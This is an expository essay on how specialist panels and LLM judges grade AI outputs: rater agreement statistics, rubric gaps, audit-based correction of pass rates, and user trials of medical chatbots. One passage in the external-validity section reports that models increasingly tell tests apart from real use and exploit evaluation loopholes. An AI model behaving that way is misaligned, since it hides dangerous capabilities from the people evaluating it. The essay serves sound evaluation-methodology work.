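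The weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five criteria, which Feng and colleagues call "moderate to high". For the fifth, how easily a reader could verify the answer, it was 0.09. On Richard Landis and Gary Koch's 1977 scale, which researchers still use widely, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and "moderate" starts at 0.41. Such labels are arbitrary, but 0.38 doesn't seem high, particularly with weights that penalize small differences only lightly. If Feng and colleagues gave the same credit for near misses in both statistics, chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 60% to 75%.

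This means that one physician's verdict on one pair of answers is weak evidence. It doesn't undermine the physicians' ranking of the four systems, because the ranking averages over 1,156 comparisons and random disagreements mostly cancel out. The physicians also worked quickly, with a median submission time of 127 seconds.

The five clinicians in the kidney study had a kappa of 0.854 on whether answers were potentially unsafe. Their question may have been easier, since recognising a dangerous answer is often simpler than choosing the better of two decent ones. Similarly, Hwang and colleagues' graders agreed much more when comparing only three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing all six, several of which were about equally good.

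Hwang and colleagues' main figure for agreement between experts was 55.0%, from a larger set of randomly assigned questions. For each pair of reports, experts could choose either report or call a tie. If all three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa about 0.33. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when only one expert called a tie, and they report that half credit for these cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%. If they actually gave full credit, the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs, and in the remaining disagreements only one expert called a tie.

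Kappa can also be misleadingly low. Suppose the two nephrologists each fail only two of the 200 answers, with no overlap. They agree on 98% of the answers, but chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01. Something similar happened in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), in which four raters scored language models' replies, day by day, to a user whose delusions were getting worse. Four of the models never left the lowest stage of the main scale. For these models, Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with several raters, was negative, even though the raters agreed about them more than about any others. A panel should therefore publish the table of counts along with kappa.

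### Why specialists disagree

Some specialists disagree badly even when the answers do differ. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated language models' responses to mental-health prompts on several factors. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, was 0.269 overall. The remaining 73% came from disagreement between raters and from measurement error.

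The disagreement in this study was systematic, so the panel could not count on solving it by hiring more people. On four factors alpha was negative, and when one expert scored a response high, the others tended to score it low. The researchers attribute this to principled differences in how the experts approach clinical work. If the disagreement had been random, adding raters could have solved the problem. When one rater's reliability is r, the average of k similar raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.269, three raters would reach about 0.52, and eleven would reach 0.80.

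Averaging doesn't help with such differences. Suppose one clinician thinks a chatbot should refer a distressed person to a crisis line at once, and another thinks it should first keep the person talking. A chatbot that refers at once gets a high mark from one and a low mark from the other, and the average is a middling score that neither would give. The experts in the study also disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, so an overall reliability figure would have made the panel look more dependable than it was on those items.

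A panel that finds low agreement has to work out whether the cause is error, a legitimate difference between schools of thought, or unclear instructions. Errors tend to be scattered across graders and criteria, and a grader who unknowingly re-marks the same output a month later may change her mark. Evidence usually settles disagreements caused by error. When reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam disagreed, sometimes one of them knew of an old paper that the others had missed. Extra graders also help catch errors, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

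Some raters are stricter than others. In the study of delusions, one rater's average score on the main scale was 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. That rater's weighted kappa with the others was about 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. The researchers used the median of the four scores, which one strict rater can't shift much. More importantly, the raters disagreed more about individual days than about when a model's behaviour changed.

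When graders disagree because they belong to different schools of thought, each grader is consistent, and the gap remains after they have seen the same evidence and read one another's reasons. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall preferences with that expert's marks on the separate criteria. One expert mostly preferred reports that were relevant and covered the necessary points, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. Both are reasonable ways to judge a research report, so the panel has to decide which one the certificate should reflect or report the results under each.

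Unclear instructions usually affect only one criterion. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same 60 replies from emotional-support chatbots on three criteria, called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe, but only 0.40 for Endorse. Since they were able to agree on the other two, the problem was probably with the Endorse criterion. But with only 60 replies, the kappa for Endorse could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Two graders are also too few to show whether a criterion is vague or the graders belong to different schools of thought on that point.

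The panel can find out by rewriting the criterion with examples and having the same people grade a fresh batch. If agreement rises, the instructions were at fault. Hwang and colleagues did something similar with citations. At first, the experts chose which claims in a report to check, and the LLM judge often checked different ones. When both checked the same claims, agreement between the experts and the judge rose from between 50% and 63% in the earlier conditions to 69% on whether claims had enough support and 75% on whether the citations were relevant.

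Low agreement between experts also affects how we should read an LLM judge's results. In the emotional-support study, two LLM judges had kappas between 0.63 and 0.72 with the average of the two experts' scores. For Endorse, that is well above the experts' agreement with each other, but the researchers warn against concluding that the judges were better than the experts. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, so the average is easier to agree with than either person.

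### Setting up the panel

The panel should match graders to outputs by subspecialty and record how close each match is, mainly because omissions are hard to see from outside a field. A general nephrologist may overlook an omission that a dialysis doctor would notice at once. Letting graders decline outputs they feel unsure about, as Hwang and colleagues did, has little downside. It may leave some subjects without a grader, but the panel can then limit its claim to the subjects that were graded.

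Graders should not know which system produced an output, or whether a person did. Feng and colleagues hid the names, used one format for all the answers, and randomised which answer came first. Such blinding is never complete. Feng and colleagues note that physicians who use OpenEvidence may have grown used to its style and prefer it without recognising it. A common format can also cause problems. Hwang and colleagues' graders consistently ranked reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the LLM judge did, and the researchers suspect that reformatting had spoiled the reports' intended presentation.

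Some of the outputs should be good human work, unlabeled, so that the panel can measure how strict its graders are. When METR did this, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. A few outputs with planted faults let the panel measure how lenient the graders are. Graders who guess that they are marking a machine's work may also be harder on it or more easily impressed. Blinding can't fully remove this bias, but including human work helps.

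Several people should grade at least some of the same items and record their marks before discussing them. With one grader per item, the panel can't calculate kappa or tell whether a grader is unusually strict. If the graders talk first, their marks will agree more, but the agreement may only mean that the most senior person spoke first. Using several graders is expensive. Hwang and colleagues had two people grade each of 200 comparisons, at 45 to 50 minutes each. That took more than 300 hours, or nearly $10,000 at the graders' average rate, and produced only one overall ranking of three reports per question.

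When graders still disagree after discussion, the panel should publish the dissenting marks and the reasons for them, because a majority vote can hide important objections. In the review of Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions counted as disputed depended on whether one dissenter was enough. A clinic choosing a chatbot learns much more from "three of five specialists thought this answer safe" than from "safe", especially if the other two thought it could kill someone. A lone dissenter may also be the only panelist who has seen the rare case that makes the answer dangerous.

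Graders should declare financial interests, such as shares in a developer, consulting fees, or payment from the company whose product they are grading. They should also declare professional interests. A translator who grades machine translations may be grading a system that could replace her, and a researcher who grades an AI's attempt at her own problem may prefer her own solution. Excluding everyone with an interest would often leave nobody who knows the subject well, so the panel may have to keep some of them and check whether their interests affected the results.

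Feng and colleagues could do this because they knew which physicians had OpenEvidence accounts and could compare them with the rest. They couldn't do the same for physicians who never took part. OpenEvidence emailed its surveys to a sample of American physicians, and those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI or in the company. A panel that recruits by open invitation should therefore report how many people it asked and how many agreed.

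## Making a few specialist judgements go further

A panel may need 1,000 answers graded but have money for specialists to grade only 200. The specialists can instead write down what a good answer must contain, so that generalists or an LLM judge can grade all 1,000. Or they can regrade a sample of answers that generalists have already graded, so that the panel can estimate how often the generalists were wrong and correct the total score.

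### Specialists write the rubric

One task in PRBench, a test of legal and financial reasoning, asks how to keep a bank's liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. The rubric gives the formula for this ratio as high-quality liquid assets divided by 30 days of net cash outflows under stress, so a generalist who doesn't know the formula only has to check whether the answer states it.

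For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each task has between 10 and 30 criteria, weighted from −10 for a severe error to +10 for something essential. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total of the positive weights. A second expert edited each rubric. Experts who had not written the task then reviewed every criterion and judged 93.9% to be accurate and relevant.

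To choose an LLM judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models mark answers to 101 of the tasks, criterion by criterion. Average Cohen's kappa with the experts was 0.603 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. They chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

The best two models therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. On macro F1, a second statistic, the experts scored slightly higher, at 0.813 against GPT-4.1's 0.802. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" marks that are right with the share of met criteria that the grader finds, and macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". Akyürek and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, but they have published the tasks and rubrics for others to check.

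HealthBench, the medical test with a rubric for each conversation, is larger, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made for this check. For each judgement, a physician decided whether a response met one of 34 criteria, and usually two physicians marked each case. The grader's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709. The grader agreed with them 55% to 75% of the time, and agreement between pairs of physicians fell in the same range.

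The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in marks to some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% to which criterion they were marking. The remaining 82% came from the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Filling in the missing details might therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, because these gaps explained only about 3% of it.

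OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has no such list of criteria for its grader. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and each model needed nine per task, so evaluating one model took more than 1,980 expert hours.

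Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so the grader achieved roughly three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. It was less reliable on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, and the researchers excluded 12 tasks that it could not grade dependably, some because they required internet access. They don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

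Agreement can be much higher when criteria leave little to judgement. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with human raters from the field on 96.2% of marks. The raters agreed with one another on 99.8%, so the grader disagreed with a rater about 19 times as often as another rater did. It gave some false fails because it required exact wording where the experts accepted an equivalent.

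An automated judge can also agree with human graders about as often as they agree with each other and still score too high. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), an automated judge's scores fell within ten points of a human grader's 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. But the judge's scores were 6.4 points higher on average than the human graders'. If a certificate required a score of 80, this judge would pass systems that human graders would score at about 74.

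Some criteria are harder to apply than others. In *Autorubric* (2026), graders disagreed on 27.9% of marks when a criterion required critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% when it required a list or a certain depth of detail. Criteria with a numerical threshold had the highest rate, 36.7%, though this was based on just 30 marks. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, a study of oil and gas drilling reports, found that smaller judge models failed to keep track of numbers and technical terms even with structured criteria. A panel could use software to check the numbers and save its better graders for the criteria that require analysis.

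### Faults that no criterion names

In all these comparisons, both graders work from the same criteria or choose between the same two outputs, so agreement shows only that they apply the standard alike. If a fault falls outside every criterion in a rubric, two graders can agree perfectly and both miss it. Experts upheld 93.9% of PRBench's criteria, but that figure doesn't measure how many criteria were missing.

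Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting errors. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 gave to questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests, and had another model insert one error into a copy of each without consulting the test's rubric. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, invented studies, and drugs that the patient should not take. An LLM judge then used the rubric to score both versions.

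The most common result on all three tests was a tie. On HealthBench, the rubric favoured the original about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half, compared with 50% by chance. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, did barely better than chance. Two other judges produced similar results on HealthBench, which suggests a better judge would not have solved the problem.

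Twelve clinical reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of their reviews, they said the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians were unanimous that wrong doses and numerical cut-offs could change the diagnosis or treatment, yet the rubrics were particularly poor at catching them. A physician writing a rubric in advance can include "recommends paracetamol" but can't list every wrong dose that a model might give.

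Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each type of error. On a subset of HealthBench, this caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors. But the graders also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after the judge's training data ended. This approach requires someone to know in advance which types of error to expect.

The planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own, and nobody had confirmed that the original answers were error-free. But the two versions in each pair were otherwise almost identical, so a rubric that covered the planted error should usually have separated them.

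A panel can check its rubric for gaps by giving specialists some answers that scored full marks, but not the rubric, and asking whether they would accept each one. In the fluid example, an answer might ask about urine output, swelling and heart failure, as the rubric requires, and then give a fluid limit ten times too high. A nephrologist would notice the error, and the panel could add a criterion for the size of the limit.

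### Who writes the criteria, and when

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared the evaluation criteria that different groups of people and language models proposed. They interviewed professionals in nutrition and mathematics teaching, and people who had sought professional help in either field. Both groups wrote criteria for three scenarios, first after reading only the prompt and again after seeing a model's outputs. Five language models did the same.

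The experts' criteria concerned facts, misconceptions and what would help the person in the long run. Lay users cared more about whether the answer was usable and well presented. The models mostly wrote procedural checks based on the immediate request. The experts produced many of their distinctive criteria before seeing any output. Afterwards, all three sources tended to write criteria about what was already in the answer.

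This convergence matters because specialists who see a fluent answer first may write criteria that fit it and overlook what it lacks, since an omission gives them nothing to react to. But Szymanski and colleagues found that experts, unlike the models, also added criteria in response to errors they saw in outputs. It therefore makes sense to have specialists write criteria from the prompt alone and then revise them after reading some outputs. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how many more faults a rubric written this way would catch.

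*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, tested on AI news reporting. In interviews, senior practitioners explained their reasoning while evaluating actual outputs. A small group turned the interviews into written standards, which different experts used to label examples. The researchers then adjusted an LLM judge until it reproduced the labels, and tested it on examples they had set aside.

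Two experts classified cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83, and the judge's F1 against the labels they settled on was 0.81. For whether a response was politically neutral, the experts' alpha was 0.72 and the judge's F1 was 0.86. The experts agreed less about which way a partisan response leaned, with an alpha of 0.65, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

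Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents each design a judge without expert help. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were poor with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' judges. The comparison favours the expert-guided judge, because the experts had defined what counted as a poor source and the agents never saw that definition or any labelled examples. A fairer test would have given another judge equally detailed standards written by people outside the field. Even the expert-guided judge's scores for the sourcing of whole responses had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

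All five researchers work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind and has an interest in showing that they work. The paper has no competing-interests statement. The researchers argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products, and the same reasoning would apply to Forum AI's study of its own method. The results are plausible, but they cover only sourcing and neutrality. The researchers say that medicine or finance would need new experts and new standards.

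### Specialists regrade a sample

If generalists grade everything, specialists can measure their errors by regrading an audit sample, a random subset of the graded outputs. Suppose generalists pass 700 of 1,000 outputs. Specialists regrade 140 of the passes and uphold 98, or 70%. They also regrade 60 of the fails and would have passed 6, or 10%. Applying these shares to all 1,000 outputs gives a corrected pass rate:

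0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.49 + 0.03 = 52%

The generalists' own figure was 70%, so the audit removes 18 points of error. The specialists need to regrade samples of both passes and fails, because regrading only passes would have missed the 3% of outputs that the generalists wrongly failed.

The corrected rate is still uncertain because the audit samples are small, and because the 1,000 outputs are themselves a sample of what the model might produce. These three sources of uncertainty add up to a variance of

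0.7² × (0.7 × 0.3)/140 + 0.3² × (0.1 × 0.9)/60 + (0.7 × 0.3) × (0.7 − 0.1)²/1,000 ≈ 0.00095

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 3.1 percentage points. Without the generalists, having specialists grade 200 random outputs would have given a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48/200), or about 3.5 points. Specialists alone would have had to grade about 264 outputs to reach 3.1 points. Having generalists grade 1,000 outputs therefore saved only about 64 specialist grades.

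Weak graders save little specialist time because their marks carry little information about what a specialist would decide. The generalists in this example agree with the specialists 76% of the time, which may sound adequate. But when they pass an output, there is still a 30% chance that a specialist would fail it. Better generalists make the same 200 specialist grades go much further:

| | Weaker generalists | Better generalists |
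|---|---|---|
| Outputs passed, of 1,000 | 700 | 520 |
| Passes upheld in the audit | 98 of 140 | 95 of 100 |
| Fails overturned in the audit | 6 of 60 | 5 of 100 |
| Corrected pass rate | 52% | 52% |
| Standard error | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Specialist grades needed for the same precision without generalists | 264 | 567 |

The better generalists can also make the estimate more precise by grading more outputs. If they graded 10,000, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points with no extra work for the specialists, but it would fall only to 3.0 points if the weaker group graded that many.

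The saving depends on r, the correlation between the two groups' marks when a pass counts as one and a fail as zero. If the audit takes passes and fails roughly in proportion, m specialist grades and n generalist grades together are worth about

1 / ((1 − r²)/m + r²/n)

specialist grades. The weaker generalists have an r of 0.55 and the better ones 0.90. When two graders pass the same share of outputs, r equals kappa, so a judge with PRBench's kappa of 0.60 would have an r of about 0.6. Even with unlimited marks from such a judge, 200 specialist marks would be worth only about 310. A judge can therefore match a second expert and still leave most of the specialist work to be done. (This applies to single marks, and scores that combine many criteria may agree more closely.)

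The specialists should regrade without seeing the original marks. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used human labels to check an LLM judge, but its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. In an audit, the same design would make the original graders look more accurate than they are.

### Carrying error rates over to the next model

When the developer releases a new model, the panel should not reuse the audit's 70% and 10% figures, because the share of passes that specialists uphold depends on how many outputs are good. If the new model were much worse, the generalists would see more bad outputs, and a larger share of their passes would be wrong.

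Two other rates from the same audit may be more stable. The audit implies that 520 of the 1,000 outputs were good, and that the generalists passed 490 of these, or 94%. This share is called the sensitivity, a. They failed 270 of the 480 bad outputs, or 56%, which is the specificity, b. If θ is the true pass rate, the generalists pass a share a of the good outputs and a share 1 − b of the bad ones, so their pass rate is

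p = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the first model, this gives (0.70 + 0.56 − 1)/(0.94 + 0.56 − 1) = 0.26/0.50 = 52%, the same as before. Now suppose the generalists pass 600 of 1,000 outputs from the new model. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.56 − 1)/0.50 = 32%. Reusing the first model's 70% and 10% would have given 46%.

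*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges, using a set of human-labelled outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested it by varying the share of good outputs in the labelled set while about half the outputs being graded were good. The corrected rate stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average. A rival method that ties the judge's scores directly to human ratings was off by 14 points when the labelled set was 30% or 70% good. But when the two sets had matching shares of good outputs, the rival was much more precise, with a confidence interval about a ninth as wide as the correction's.

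The correction carries over to a new model only if a grader's chance of being right depends on whether the output is good or bad, and not on which model produced it. The graders, their instructions and the type of task must stay the same. The new model's faults must also be about as easy to spot as the old model's, which is the hardest condition to meet. For example, a grader might catch 80% of treatment errors but only 10% of dosage errors. If the old model makes both equally often, the grader catches 45% of its errors. If the new model has mostly learned to choose the right treatment, and nine in ten of its errors are about dosage, the grader catches only 17%.

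Dividing by a + b − 1 magnifies such changes. This number, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who passes good and bad outputs equally often. In the invented example it is about 0.5, so dividing by it roughly doubles the effect of errors in the rates. If the new model's failures were subtler and the generalists caught 45% of them instead of 56%, they would pass about 67.5% of its outputs when only 32% were good. The panel, using the old rates, would report that 47% were good.

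Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. Two LLM judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. In mathematics, one judge's J was 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, close enough that sharing error rates might be reasonable. In biology, the same judge's J was 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's.

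In the biology comparison, using shared error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In simulations with a poor judge whose J differed widely between models, correcting with shared rates did worse than not correcting. Methods that used human labels for each model were more dependable. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing anything, and warns that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

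Small labelled sets can make corrected results unreliable even when the error rates carry over. The study of recommenders had only three labelled examples of one kind in a film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled outputs for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points. According to the paper, more labels would have narrowed this range but would not have shown that the error rates applied to the outputs being graded.

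*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more evidence of its judge's accuracy. The judge, which decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers assumed that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs. They may hold for pairs of the same kind, but a panel moving to a new AI model should audit some of the new outputs before relying on them.

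### Deciding whether a judge may replace specialists

A panel may want to stop using specialists for grading altogether. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose keeping an LLM judge if its agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the experts' agreement with each other. They have not yet applied this test to their own system, which coaches dental hygiene students. A judge can pass such a test easily in a small study. If each expert grades only ten outputs, even a poor judge will probably be indistinguishable from an expert.

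The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror published in 2025, treats an LLM judge as an inadequate substitute for specialists until the evidence shows otherwise. It needs at least three specialists who have all graded the same outputs. Suppose three nephrologists, A, B and C, and an LLM judge each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. For each answer, the test compares A's mark and the judge's mark to see which better matches those of B and C.

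Suppose that, of 100 answers, A and the judge match equally well on 80, the judge matches better on 8, and A matches better on 12. The judge is then at least as good as A on 88% of the answers, and A is at least as good as the judge on 92%, so the judge falls short by four percentage points.

The test allows some shortfall because a judge is cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points when the humans are experts and 10 points when they are crowd workers, since replacing experts saves more. The panel then tests whether the data show that the judge's true shortfall is below the allowance. Here the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a measured shortfall of four points clearly shows that the true shortfall is below 20, but doesn't show that it is below 10.

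The panel repeats this with B set aside, then C, and adjusts for running three tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the specialists, which here means two of the three. With very few answers, the standard error would be larger and the judge would usually fail, so the panel can't get a favourable result by collecting less data.

The result depends heavily on the allowance. Twenty points may be sensible when a mistake wastes an afternoon, but a panel certifying medical advice has reason to set a smaller one, because wrong marks could harm patients. The test also measures the judge against the specialists' marks, so any mistake they share carries over into the result. If the specialists disagree a lot, the test is easier for the judge to pass.

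It is also a poor test of whether a judge can find rare failures. Suppose all three nephrologists agree that 97 of the 100 answers are safe and three are unsafe. A judge that marks everything as safe would fall only three points short of each specialist, and would easily pass without catching any of the unsafe answers. A panel can guard against this by including many more unsafe answers than occur naturally and reporting the judge's results on them separately.

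DeShong and colleagues' earlier steps could still save specialists some work. Before involving any expert, they check judges for missing or constant scores, compare the judges with one another, and look for favouritism toward related models. In their trial, these checks exposed truncated answers and one judge's reports of invented facts that no other judge supported. They acknowledge that judges can pass all these checks, agree with one another, and still be wrong.

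### The cost of missed failures

A panel that wants to certify a failure rate below 1% needs 299 attempts without a failure, as calculated earlier, if the graders miss nothing. If they catch only 60% of failures, a system that fails 1% of the time will appear to fail 0.6% of the time. The panel then needs 0.994ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.994 ≈ 497.8, or 498 attempts with no recorded failure. As a rule of thumb, the panel can divide the original number by the share of failures that the graders catch.

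That share also has to be known, and regrading a random sample won't reveal it when failures are rare. If a system fails 1% of the time and graders catch 60% of the failures, only about four in every 1,000 outputs are failures that the graders passed. Specialists who regraded 200 passes would expect to find fewer than one. To show directly that fewer than 1% of the passes are bad, they would have to regrade 299 of them without finding a failure, so the generalists would have saved them no work.

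The panel can plant faults instead, as Farrow and colleagues did. If specialists plant 20 faults and the graders catch 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be as low as 36%, and the panel would then need about 830 clean attempts. If the graders catch 60 of 100 planted faults, the true rate could be as low as 50%, and the panel would need about 600.

False alarms matter less than missed failures, because a specialist can look again at anything the graders reject. This suggests choosing graders who catch as many failures as possible, even if they also flag many good outputs. Farrow and colleagues tried a check that breaks an answer into separate claims and searches for evidence for each. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors that the rubric had missed. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, though some of those claims may have been real mistakes.

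If the check performed equally well on the model's real failures, a panel using it would need about 385 attempts, and specialists would have to examine roughly 213 flagged answers. That is about 29% fewer than the 299 they would grade without the check. The saving would grow if better search sources reduced false alarms.

The 498 figure also assumes that the graders have some chance of catching every kind of failure. If they catch every wrong number but never notice a missing question about heart failure, no number of clean attempts will show how often a chatbot leaves that question out. Planted faults can expose this blind spot only if the person planting them thinks to include an answer with the question missing.

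## Testing under the conditions of use

A panel could solve all of these problems and still miss how patients use a chatbot, if its questions don't resemble theirs and nobody watches what they do with the answers. Suppose nephrologists wrote the questions, the graders missed nothing, and the chatbot gave 299 safe answers in a row. A dialysis patient could still ask it "can i drink more when its hot", forget to mention dialysis, read only the first line of the reply, and fill a glass.

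External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations of the most advanced models to have it, meaning that results must be calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. A panel can state the intended conditions in its claim, as makers of self-driving cars do with an operational design domain, and still be wrong about whether the result holds under those conditions.

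A test result may not carry over to real use for many reasons. Real questions differ from test questions, and users leave things out or ignore good advice. Code that works alone may break inside a larger system, and in computer security an opponent can fight back. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Better grading would not help, since graders see only what the model did during the test.

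### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 British adults in 2024 and asked each to read one or two of ten scenarios as if they were the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that influenced their choice.

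Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

Doctors did their work before the trial began. Three of them revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right course of action for each. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. A program could then mark the participants' answers against these lists, allowing for some misspellings.

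When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose actions about as well as the control group did, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

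The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out something the model needed. Users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, well below their rate when given the full text.

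Users then lost about half of what remained. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The models also made mistakes that a single run of each scenario might not reveal. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

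A more realistic test would reveal only some of this loss. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the trial to separate that part from the rest. The models scored 95% on the doctors' text, 83% on single messages written by patients, and 64% when a full conversation was allowed. The remaining fall, to 34%, came after the model had replied, when users decided what to believe and report.

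By this estimate, better test conversations could have revealed 31 points of the 61-point fall, but finding the other 30 required watching people make decisions. Raman and colleagues caution that each step's contribution depends on the order in which they make the changes, and that the numbers may not apply elsewhere. The two parts still need different remedies. A developer could train a model to ask about missing symptoms, but that wouldn't help a user who gets the right answer and disregards it.

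A study by Bean and colleagues gives a panel little reason to trust simulated patients, played by a second language model, in place of real ones. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied less than people's, and in most cases either every attempt succeeded or none did. How well they did on a scenario was only weakly related to how often real users chose the right action, and showed no relationship with how often real users named a relevant condition. These comparisons are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios.

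Exam scores were no better at predicting how well users would do. Even when a model scored over 80% on licensing questions about a condition, its users sometimes succeeded less than 20% of the time on the matching scenario.

The participants in the trial were not ill, and they earned £2.25 each. Someone with a real and frightening headache might describe it more carefully, or panic and describe it badly. All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out symptoms. Someone would have to repeat the trial with them to find out, because neither the exam scores nor the simulations predicted its results.

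### Novices in a laboratory

For dangerous capabilities, the person using the model may be someone who wants to cause harm, and the question is how much further the model gets them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this with a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone, to find out whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its output. The people without the model should have search engines and other ordinary tools, since would-be attackers have them too.

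*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone for eight weeks on biology tasks that were a safe stand-in for work that someone could misuse. Half the participants had only the internet, and the others also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

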